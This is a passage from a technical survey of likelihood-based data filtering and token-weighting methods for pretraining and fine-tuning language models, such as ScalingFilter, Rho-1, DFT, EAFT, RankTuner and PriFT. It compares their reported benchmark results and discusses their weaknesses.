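ScalingFilter applies the subtraction to whole web documents. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ScalingFilter*, scored each document with two GPT-2 models trained on the same text, one with 124 million parameters and one with 774 million:

$$d=\frac{\text{perplexity under the small model}}{\text{perplexity under the large model}}=e^{L_{\text{small}}-L_{\text{large}}}$$

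They kept the 70 per cent of documents with the highest ratio. The Chinchilla formula from the first section can be used to estimate a typical ratio. The entropy constant and the training-data term are the same for both models, so they cancel, leaving a difference in loss of 0.72 − 0.39 = 0.33, or a ratio of about 1.4. Random digits should have a ratio close to 1 because neither model can predict them. A repeated notice should also have a ratio close to 1 because both models predict it well, so this method avoids the main weakness of filters that keep low-perplexity text.

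The argument for keeping documents with high ratios relies on an earlier finding that larger models bring more benefit on better datasets. That finding is about whole datasets, so applying it to single documents requires an extra assumption. Ahdritz and colleagues use a similar contrast in their larger-model test to label single tokens, but they don't treat the result as a measure of quality.

Li and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from each filtered dataset. They measured average accuracy on a range of language tasks and scored diversity by how much the documents differ in meaning.

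| Filter | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 48.2% | 52.5 |
| Perplexity, middle 70% | 50.2% | 50.0 |
| Classifier | 50.7% | 54.0 |
| ScalingFilter | 51.3% | 54.7 |

ScalingFilter beat the perplexity filter by 1.1 points of accuracy, and unlike that filter it didn't reduce diversity. But the gain depends on the choice of models. When the smaller model had 335 million parameters instead of 124 million, accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent, slightly below the perplexity filter's.

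### Selecting single tokens with Rho-1

Rho-1 applies the subtraction to each token. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in the ordinary way on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens at regular intervals.

| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
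|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell from high to low | 26% |
| Rose from low to high | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

The model learned to predict about 70 per cent (26 out of 37) of the tokens that started with a high loss, so a filter that dropped high-loss tokens at the start would have removed mostly learnable text. Lin and colleagues suggest that the loss of the remaining tokens stayed high because they are inherently unpredictable. They also found many noisy tokens among those with fluctuating losses.

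Their method scores each token by its excess loss, the loss of the model in training minus that of a reference model trained on clean text:

$$L_\Delta=L_{\text{current}}-L_{\text{reference}}$$

The model reads the whole text but trains only on the 60 or 70 per cent of tokens with the highest excess loss. For mathematics, the reference model trained on half a billion tokens of curated problems and text written by GPT models. Selecting tokens this way raised TinyLlama's average on nine mathematical benchmarks from 21.6 with ordinary training to 38.1, and the larger Mistral-7B's from 55.8 to 66.2. In a general test with 80 billion tokens, TinyLlama's average over 15 benchmarks rose by 6.8 points.

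Much of the mathematical gain probably came from the curated text, which the ordinarily trained models never saw, even indirectly. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model and screened out noisy tokens using the reference model's loss and entropy, without subtraction. The average score on six benchmarks rose only from 21.5 to 24.8. Using the loss alone raised it to 23.9, which is modest evidence in favour of plain likelihood scoring.

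### Tests since 2025

These four methods date from 2010 to 2024, and their tests used n-gram models, image classifiers and language models that are now old. Two 2026 papers compare Rho-1 with ordinary training on newer models. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues) tests it in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses high-quality text. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues) tests it in fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

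| Test | Model | Ordinary training | Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, average of ten benchmarks | OLMo-1B | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| | SmolLM3-3B | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| | Youtu-LLM-2B | 36.8 | 32.2 |
| Fine-tuning, MATH benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 | 47.3 |

Rho-1 was clearly worse in four of the six comparisons and slightly better in the other two. Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to get the best out of Rho-1. The mid-training text was also already clean, which left less noise to remove. The excess loss does contain useful information, since Rho-1 beat random token selection by 1.5 to 4.9 points in Wu and colleagues' tests. But dropping tokens also does harm, and in these comparisons the harm usually outweighed the benefit of choosing them well. On the Llama and Gemma models, however, Rho-1 preserved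 general abilities 4 to 6 points better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues keep every token and change its weight only slightly. Their reference is a version of the same model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. They subtract the passage's average excess loss from each token's, which gives $\hat L_\Delta$, and compute the weight

$$w=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\hat L_\Delta}},\;0.8,\;1.2\right)$$

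A token with an average excess loss gets a weight of 1, and the weight reaches its limits when the excess loss is about 0.4 above or below the average. The method improved on ordinary training by 5.2 points for OLMo-1B and 1.8 for each of the other two models. It differs from Rho-1 in both its reference model and its weights, so the result doesn't show which change helped more.

### Comparing long and short contexts

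The second model can also be the same model with less to read. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, wanted to train models to use information from much earlier in a text. They score each token by how much its log-probability changes when the model sees a long context instead of a short one:

$$s=\big|\log p_{\text{short}}(y)-\log p_{\text{long}}(y)\big|$$

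One example is a phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, "inspired by the prints in one of Melquíades' books". Melquíades was last mentioned 10,000 tokens earlier, outside the short-context model's window.

| Token | Loss, short context | Loss, long context | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 4.40 | 4.54 | 0.14 |
| Mel | 4.84 | 3.76 | 1.08 |

Both tokens have a high loss, but the start of the name gets much more weight because it depends on the distant text, while "one" is hard to predict however much the model has read. Because the score is an absolute value, it also gives more weight to tokens that the long-context model predicts *worse*, on the grounds that the model could still learn them.

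Helm and colleagues used the score to extend Llama-3 8B's context from about 8,000 tokens to about 32,000. Ordinary training gave a result of 44.4 on the LongBench tests. Training only on the highest-scoring tokens gave 45.1 when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the short-context probabilities, and 46.5 when the model in training supplied the probabilities for both contexts. However, using the model in training for both reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with short questions, from 63.4 to 60.2 per cent, while using the frozen copy left it almost unchanged.

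### What the second model costs

*No Train No Gain* (2023), a study of efficient training methods for language models, lists three steps in RHO-LOSS that require extra computation: training the reference model, running it once over all the data, and scoring candidates during training. Developers can reuse the results of the first two across many training runs, but they must repeat the third in each run. Scoring an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring 320 examples to train on 32 takes over three times as much computation as the training step. Other machines can do the scoring in parallel. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS still needed 2.7 times less computation overall than random selection to reach the same accuracy, because it trained for far fewer steps.

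In ScalingFilter, running the small model adds only about 16 per cent to the compute needed to score with the large one, if compute is proportional to the number of parameters. But running either model over a whole web crawl takes a lot of compute. Helm and colleagues note that keeping a frozen copy of the model loaded doubles the memory needed.

Some newer methods avoid training a reference model. *ssToken* (2025) compares the model with an earlier version of itself and adds a score based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. In Wu and colleagues' tests, its MATH scores ranged from 0.8 points below Rho-1's to 1.9 above. *ESLM* (2025) argues that reference models take a lot of compute and may not generalise well, so it trains on the tokens with the highest loss or entropy under the model itself. This takes less compute, but without a second model it can't cancel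 the entropy of the text.

### Where the comparison fails

A reference model favours text like its own training data. Li and colleagues tested DSIR, the filter that selects documents resembling a target collection. It gave an accuracy of 50.5 per cent when the target was a set of popular web pages, but 48.2 per cent, the same as random selection, when the target was Wikipedia. A reference model can also favour a particular style. The tokens that Huang and colleagues' reference model predicted much better than the base model included "Therefore", "So" and the command that puts a box around a final answer. They interpreted these as important reasoning steps, but Zhang and colleagues attributed similar outliers in their data to style.

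Errors that both models make also cancel. If both have learned the same popular falsehood, a sentence that repeats it has a low loss under each model and a sentence that corrects it has a high loss under each, so the difference is near zero for both sentences. A larger model may even predict a common misconception better than a small one, and then ScalingFilter would favour the false sentence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss factual errors.

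Correct text can also look worthless because it is new to both models. Both give a high loss to an accurate report of an event that neither was trained on, just as they do to scrambled text. RHO-LOSS has this bias by design. In one test, Mindermann and colleagues kept all the pictures from 20 classes but only 6 per cent of those from the other 80. Their method chose the rare classes somewhat less often than random selection did. This suits a model that will rarely be used on those classes, but they warn that it could harm performance on data about minority groups. They suggest training the reference model on a balanced held-out set. For text, that would mean including the dialects, languages and subjects that the developer wants to keep.

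## Handling low-probability tokens in fine-tuning

People or stronger models usually write the example answers specifically for fine-tuning, so outright errors tend to be rarer than on the web. The model has also already learned a great deal by this stage, and the tokens to which it assigns low probability change it most. A developer therefore has to decide how far training should shift the model's predictions toward such a token, even when the token is correct. Researchers have proposed many rules for this since 2025, and some lead to opposite treatment of the same token.

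### The rules and their reasons

Most of the rules multiply the loss on each target token by a weight $w$, which is 1 in ordinary fine-tuning.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weights the loss on each target token by the model's current probability for that token, $w=p_y$. The argument for it compares SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for text it generates. As *Probability-Entropy Calibration* summarises the argument, ordinary SFT has the same gradient as reinforcement learning that gives a reward of $1/p_y$ whenever the model produces the target token. The reward is 20 for a token with a probability of 0.05 and 10,000 for one with a probability of 0.0001. Multiplying by $p_y$ makes the reward 1 for every token. But the model produces the target token only a fraction $p_y$ of the time, so the average reward in ordinary SFT is already 1 for every token. The comparison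 alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer DFT.

*ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets $w=1$ if $p_y$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and $w=0$ otherwise. It argues that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable wording, and that training a model to copy one phrasing teaches it to avoid others that are just as good.

Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT) ignores the target's probability and uses the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens, divided by its maximum:

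$$w=\frac{H_{20}}{\ln 20}$$

Diao and colleagues designed their method to suppress confident conflicts, which are tokens that contradict a firm prediction by the model. They argue that fitting such a token requires large changes to the model, which may overwrite useful knowledge.

RankTuner, the method in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, sorts the vocabulary by probability and compares the target's rank $R$ with the expected rank, which is the average rank of tokens drawn from the model's prediction:

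$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\sum_i i\,p_{(i)},\qquad w=2^{\,f(\mathbb{E}[R])-f(R)},\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{\log_2(x+1)}$$

Here $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest probability. With 20 equally likely words, the expected rank is 10.5, so a word in the middle of the list gets a weight of about 1. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, the expected rank is 1.05, and the less likely word gets a weight of 1.26. RankTuner is meant to strengthen learning where the model was confidently wrong, such as on the final number in a solution, and to put less emphasis on replaceable words such as "essentially".

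During training, RankTuner uses an approximation based on the probability and entropy:

$$w=(p_y\,s)^{-K},\qquad K=\frac{1}{[\log_2(\xi+1)]^2}$$

The quantity $s$ is a lower bound on the expected rank. It equals $1+2^H/4$ when the entropy $H$ is at least 2 bits, and 2 minus the highest probability otherwise. The quantity $\xi$ is the larger of $R$ and $s$. For mathematics data, RankTuner also multiplies the weight by $p_y$.

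LP-SFT keeps the ordinary loss and adds a term that protects the alternatives to the target token:

$$-\log p_y+\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,\hat p)$$

Here $\hat q$ and $\hat p$ are the probabilities that the original and current models assign to the original model's ten most probable tokens, excluding the target and rescaled to add up to 1. The target can gain any amount of probability without penalty as long as the alternatives keep the same proportions to one another. For example, after "The food was", the target "delicious" can rise from 50 to 90 per cent while "expensive" and "bland" each fall from 25 to 5 per cent.

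The table applies these rules to the three cases from the section on correcting for entropy: a valid word that is one of 20 equally likely words, a confident conflict in which the word has a probability of 0.05 and another word has 0.95, and a wrong word with a probability of 0.0001 where there are 20 equally likely alternatives.

| Rule | Valid word in an open context | Confident conflict | Wrong word in an open context |
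|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| ProFit, threshold of 0.05 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EAFT | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| RankTuner, rank formula | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| RankTuner, training formula | 1.06 | 3.23 | 1.45 |
| RankTuner, training formula for mathematics | 0.053 | 0.16 | 0.00015 |
| LP-SFT (weight on the target's loss) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ most on the confident conflict. EAFT weights it a fifteenth as much as the valid word, while RankTuner's training formula weights it three times as much as the valid word. The training formula weights it much more heavily than the rank formula does because it replaces the target's rank, which is 2 here, with $1/p_y$, which is 20.

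DFT gives the valid word 500 times the weight of the wrong word but can't distinguish the valid word from the confident conflict. EAFT distinguishes the valid word from the confident conflict but not from the wrong word, because the entropy is the same whichever word the writer used. IDFT, which combines probability and entropy, leaves the valid word's weight at 0.05 and reduces the other two almost to zero.

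Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give a useful way to read these numbers. For weights between 0 and 1, they show that multiplying the loss by $w$ has the same effect on a training step as replacing the target vector $e_y$ with

$$Q=w\,e_y+(1-w)\,p$$

The weight in DFT sets how much of the training target comes from the text, and the rest comes from the model's own prediction. When the model confidently predicts a different token and gives the one in the text a probability of 0.05, ordinary fine-tuning pushes that probability towards 1. At that step, DFT pushes it only towards $0.05+0.95\times0.05$, or about 0.1.

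Xie and colleagues also point out a weakness of using $p_y$ as the measure of trust. DFT reduces learning from doubtful text, but also from text containing the knowledge that fine-tuning should provide. Their own method, Target-SFT, fills the remaining share partly with a teacher model's prediction, so the model can still learn an answer that the teacher predicts correctly. Target-SFT outperformed the alternatives across ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset, but it requires a suitable teacher.

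### Replaceable wording or missing knowledge

To test whether improbable tokens are mostly replaceable, Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens in several reference answers to the same question as core (essential to the reasoning) or trivial (interchangeable choices of style). They then computed each token's probability with Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probabilities, while trivial tokens had a long tail of low ones, and the two distributions differed significantly ($p = 10^{-6}$). But this result doesn't show what share of improbable tokens are trivial, which a developer would need to know before masking them all.

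Training a model on several answers to each question is a more direct way to teach it that several phrasings are acceptable. Liu and colleagues tried three reference answers per question instead of one. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 34.1 to 33.5 per cent. Scores on MATH-500 rose slightly, but the model still followed instructions less well than before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suggest that the different answers pulled the model in conflicting directions. Three whole answers also diverge after a few words, so most contexts still have only one continuation. Groot and colleagues succeeded with this idea, but they had dozens of human guesses for every context.

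They then compared ProFit with other rules on 2,000 examples of general instructions, averaging the scores over five benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7 | 28.5 | 30.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 | 41.4 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1 | 51.2 | 56.4 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
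| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

ProFit beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.9 points on Qwen3-4B but by only 0.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Two benchmarks account for about nine-tenths of the gain on Qwen. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's score from 82.5 to 55.4, while ProFit raised it to 87.6. On instruction following, Qwen scored 31.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 48.9 with ProFit. Much of ProFit's benefit on Qwen therefore came from avoiding the damage that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's GSM8K score, so there was less damage to avoid.

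Training only on tokens *below* the threshold gave Liu and colleagues consistently worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in medicine. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B several times on 10,000 medical exam questions, selecting different tokens each time, and tested each version on three medical benchmarks. They computed the probabilities and entropies with a frozen copy of the original model.

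| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.4% |
| All | 33.4% |
| More probable half | 30.6% |
| Less probable half | 35.7% |
| Half with lower entropy | 27.4% |
| Half with higher entropy | 33.9% |
| All, weighted by probability | 35.8% |

Training on only the less probable half of the answer tokens improved the model more than training on the full answers, while training on the more probable half left it slightly worse than before training. This result would be hard to explain if the improbable tokens were mostly noise or replaceable wording. They probably included many medical facts that the model hadn't learned.

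Weighting every token by its probability worked as well as selecting the less probable half, although weighting favours the more probable tokens. Both results could be explained if tokens of middling probability are the most useful. With a weight of $p$, the initial gradient on a token's score has size $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at a probability of 0.5 and close to zero at both extremes. Selecting the less probable half also excludes the tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because no group contained only tokens of middling probability.

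### Whether to learn from confident misses

To test their suspicion about confident conflicts, Diao and colleagues masked the tokens in the lowest 15 per cent for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated the loss of general ability that ordinary fine-tuning caused. It is the most direct evidence that a limited set of tokens causes much of that loss. However, they say masking also made the model learn the new subject less effectively, which is why EAFT lowers weights gradually instead.

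They then fine-tuned three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with correct answers written by a much larger Qwen model. The general tests cover knowledge, following instructions and interpreting Chinese pronouns.

| Model | Tests | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
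| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

EAFT scored within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in mathematics and preserved general ability better on all three models. The size of this benefit depends on the choice of tests. On Qwen3-4B, the pronoun test alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the loss in general ability from ordinary fine-tuning. DFT did worse than EAFT in every row, which suggests that its low weights also suppressed useful learning in open contexts.

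EAFT has a drawback that wouldn't show up in these benchmarks. If a model confidently predicts something false or out of date, the tokens that correct it are confident conflicts, so EAFT reduces the weight of the tokens the developer most wants the model to learn. RankTuner instead treats these tokens as the most valuable.

To support RankTuner, *Probability-Entropy Calibration* first tests how strongly different scores respond to noise. It inserts an irrelevant sentence, such as one about aerobic exercise, into the middle of 100 out of 1,000 mathematics solutions. It then ranks all the tokens by entropy, by loss and by RankTuner's weight, and examines the top tenth of each ranking. It also ranks whole examples by the average score of the inserted sentence or, in the untouched solutions, of a passage of the same length.

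| Score | Share of top tokens that are noise | Share of noise tokens in the top tenth | Corrupted examples in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.5% | 55% | 77 |
| Loss | 3.3% | 40% | 77 |
| RankTuner | 2.2% | 26% | 9 |

A random ranking would put 10 per cent of the noise tokens in the top tenth and about 10 corrupted examples in the top 100. RankTuner gives more weight to tokens with high scores, so it is better for RankTuner if less noise ranks near the top. The test isn't evidence against DFT or ProFit, because they give less weight to tokens with a high loss. The test also uses the rank formula, not the training formula. The training formula gives the wrong word in an open context a weight of 1.45 instead of 1.04, so it may respond more strongly to noise.

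The same figures support using likelihood to filter passages, but not single tokens. Scoring by average loss identified 77 of the 100 corrupted examples, although the test specified where to look. Noise made up about 0.8 per cent of all tokens, and about 97 per cent of the tokens with the highest losses were part of the original solutions.

*Probability-Entropy Calibration* also compares the rules after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 10,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. The table shows the share of problems solved in a single attempt, then the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, both averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

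| Training | One attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 56.0% |
| EAFT | 26.2% | 59.9% |
| DFT | 38.6% | 56.7% |
| RankTuner | 40.7% | 66.3% |

RankTuner did far better than EAFT here, but most of the difference on one attempt comes from multiplying by the probability, which DFT also does. RankTuner's additional factor improved on DFT by 2.1 points with one attempt and 9.5 with 16 attempts. This factor triples the confident conflict's weight relative to the valid word's, but the conflict's weight is still only 0.16. The result therefore supports giving confident misses more weight than DFT does, but much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

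### How weighting can narrow a model's answers

DFT improved Qwen3-8B's score on a single attempt by 5.5 points but lowered the share of problems it could solve in 16 attempts. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent at problems it could already solve but loses rarer approaches that solved others. Wang and colleagues trace the drop to DFT's use of weights from the model being trained, which change as the model learns.

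DFT's pull on a token is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.0475 at 0.05. The likelier token gains probability faster, and its weight rises with its probability. The less likely token's probability stays much lower, and updates from the rest of the data can reduce it further, which also lowers the token's weight.

Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens in 64 held-out medical answers into five equal groups by their probability under the original model. During training with DFT, the median probability quickly approached 1 in the groups that started highest and fell towards 0 in the lowest group. The weights DFT gave the tokens soon reflected the effects of training more than the model's original knowledge.

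PriFT takes the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. Its simplest version, PriFT-prob, uses the same formula as DFT and differs only in where the probabilities come from. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average over 16 attempts | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
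| Ordinary | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| PriFT-prob | 39.7% | 68.6% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% |

Freezing the token weights raised the share of problems solved in 16 attempts by almost 15 points. The frozen copy has to be of the original model, because in the medical experiment a frozen copy that had already trained on 2,000 examples produced clearly worse weights. Scoring the data with the frozen copy takes one extra pass, which adds about a sixth to the computation if training makes two passes. The developer can store one number per token, so the copy doesn't have to stay in memory.

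PriFT-mass adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more probable than the target, and trains on the target only if the total is at least 0.5. In the three cases it gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, so it keeps the valid word and drops the other two. But it keeps the valid word only because the 20 words are exactly tied. If their probabilities differed even slightly, only the ten most probable would pass. The least probable would have a total of only about 0.05. The rule also can't correct a model's confident mistakes, because it drops the tokens that would correct them.

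Wang and colleagues developed LP-SFT, which addresses the loss of variety by protecting the words that the training text didn't use. They measured how often fine-tuning eliminated plausible alternatives. They counted an alternative as plausible if the original model gave it a probability of at least 5 per cent, and as eliminated if the fine-tuned model gave it less than 0.1 per cent. In fine-tuning on general instructions, the ordinary method eliminated 3.7 to 13.3 per cent of the plausible alternatives, DFT about 70 per cent, and LP-SFT 0.8 to 1.8 per cent.

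The protective term leaves out the target token because including it would make the term oppose the ordinary loss. If the target were included and had 50 per cent of the probability in the protected group, and $\mu$ were 1 as in the main experiments, training could not raise the target's probability above 75 per cent.

When Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned on a mixture of instructions, code and mathematics, LP-SFT did best, but the model still scored lower than before fine-tuning. Its average over nine measures was 66.8 before fine-tuning, 65.3 after LP-SFT, 60.5 after EAFT, 58.6 after ordinary training and 52.3 after DFT. LP-SFT also gives wrong tokens the same weight as ordinary training does, so it doesn't protect against errors in the data.

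Concern about variety has also led to a rule that is nearly the reverse of EAFT. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) mask the tokens with the highest entropy and those where the model has moved furthest from its original predictions. They reason that training the model to copy one option where it is uncertain needlessly narrows the range of its answers. After training on 3,000 long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 41.7 per cent of problems on one attempt with their method, compared with 41.0 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 63.3 to 68.4 per cent. The method also adds two terms that keep the masked predictions varied and close to the original ones, so masking may not account for all of the improvement.

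### What the model already knows

In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, ignoring improbable tokens helped a model that knew mathematics well, but down-weighting them failed on unfamiliar puzzles. Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study this dependence on prior knowledge with a family of losses:

$$\frac{1-p_y^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary loss, $-\log p_y$. At $\alpha=1$, it has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the target's logit has magnitude $p_y^{\alpha}(1-p_y)$, which is greatest when $p_y=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=10$, the model learns most from tokens it already gives a probability of about 0.91, and almost nothing from those below 0.5.

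They measured prior knowledge by the average probability that a model gives to the target tokens before fine-tuning.

| Subject | Average probability before fine-tuning | Loss that worked better |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 to 0.81 | $1-p_y$ |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | no clear difference |
| Unfamiliar text puzzles | about 0.01 | $-\log p_y$ |

Code gave the same result as mathematics, and instructions in languages with little training data gave the same result as the puzzles. The average probability is easy to compute before fine-tuning, but it also depends on how open-ended the text is, so a collection of stories would have a low average even under a model that writes excellent stories.

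Prior knowledge doesn't explain every result for DFT either. The next table lists five comparisons, four of them in mathematics. Each row uses its own set of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Model and example answers | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NuminaMath solutions | 33.1 | 25.1 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath solutions | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
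| Qwen2.5-32B, solutions by a larger Qwen model | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, long reasoning solutions | 29.7 | 41.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 17.1 | 26.7 | 22.4 |

DFT won clearly on NuminaMath and lost in the other three comparisons. Much of the evidence for probability weighting comes from NuminaMath, where ordinary fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B worse. In the three comparisons that DFT lost, ordinary fine-tuning improved the model by 10 to 23 points. Giving low-probability tokens less weight may help when the example answers are worse than the model's own, but slow learning when they are better. The second row fits this explanation less well, since Llama improved with ordinary fine-tuning and improved more with DFT. A developer should therefore include ordinary fine-tuning in any comparison and check whether it helps or harms the model.

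### Choosing whole answers and correcting a finished model

A developer can also change the training answers instead of the loss. According to Xie and colleagues, GRAPE, a 2025 method, selects answers that have a high likelihood under the model. This reduces the mismatch between the model and the data, so fine-tuning has fewer improbable tokens to fit.

Likelihood is a more reasonable guide here than in a web filter if the developer compares several answers to the same question and has already checked that they are correct. The comparison can't remove a whole subject or genre, and a low score is more likely to reflect an unfamiliar phrasing or method. Without the check, selecting by likelihood could favour errors. On the questions that Zhang and colleagues' model always got wrong, it gave a higher likelihood to its own wrong solutions than to the correct ones. Even among correct answers,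 the most likely one may teach the model least, as when a long routine calculation is chosen over a short, elegant proof.

In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li and colleagues object to all the weighting rules because their weights are never negative. A positive weight always raises the target token's score and a weight of zero has no effect, so neither can reverse a harmful change the model has already learned. They limit this claim to the target token's part of the loss, because training on other tokens can still undo the change.

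SCALE first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and stores the changes separately from the original weights. It then freezes the original weights and the changes, and learns a multiplier $\lambda$ for the changes in each part of the network. The multiplier can differ from token to token. A multiplier of 1 keeps a change as it is, values between 0 and 1 weaken it, negative values reverse it and values above 1 strengthen it. SCALE chooses the multipliers that make the model's predictions most certain, as measured by the predictions' entropy.

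On five mathematics benchmarks, SCALE averaged 37.8, 43.6 and 36.6 per cent with three Qwen models, compared with 32.8, 37.5 and 34.7 for DFT. SCALE's scores are probably too high, because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multiplier and reported the one that did best on the same benchmarks.

SCALE also depends on the model's existing preferences. Li and colleagues show why using a simplified choice between a correct and an incorrect answer. If the correct answer is already more probable, lowering the entropy strengthens helpful changes and weakens harmful ones. If the incorrect answer is more probable, lowering the entropy makes the model more certain of its mistake.
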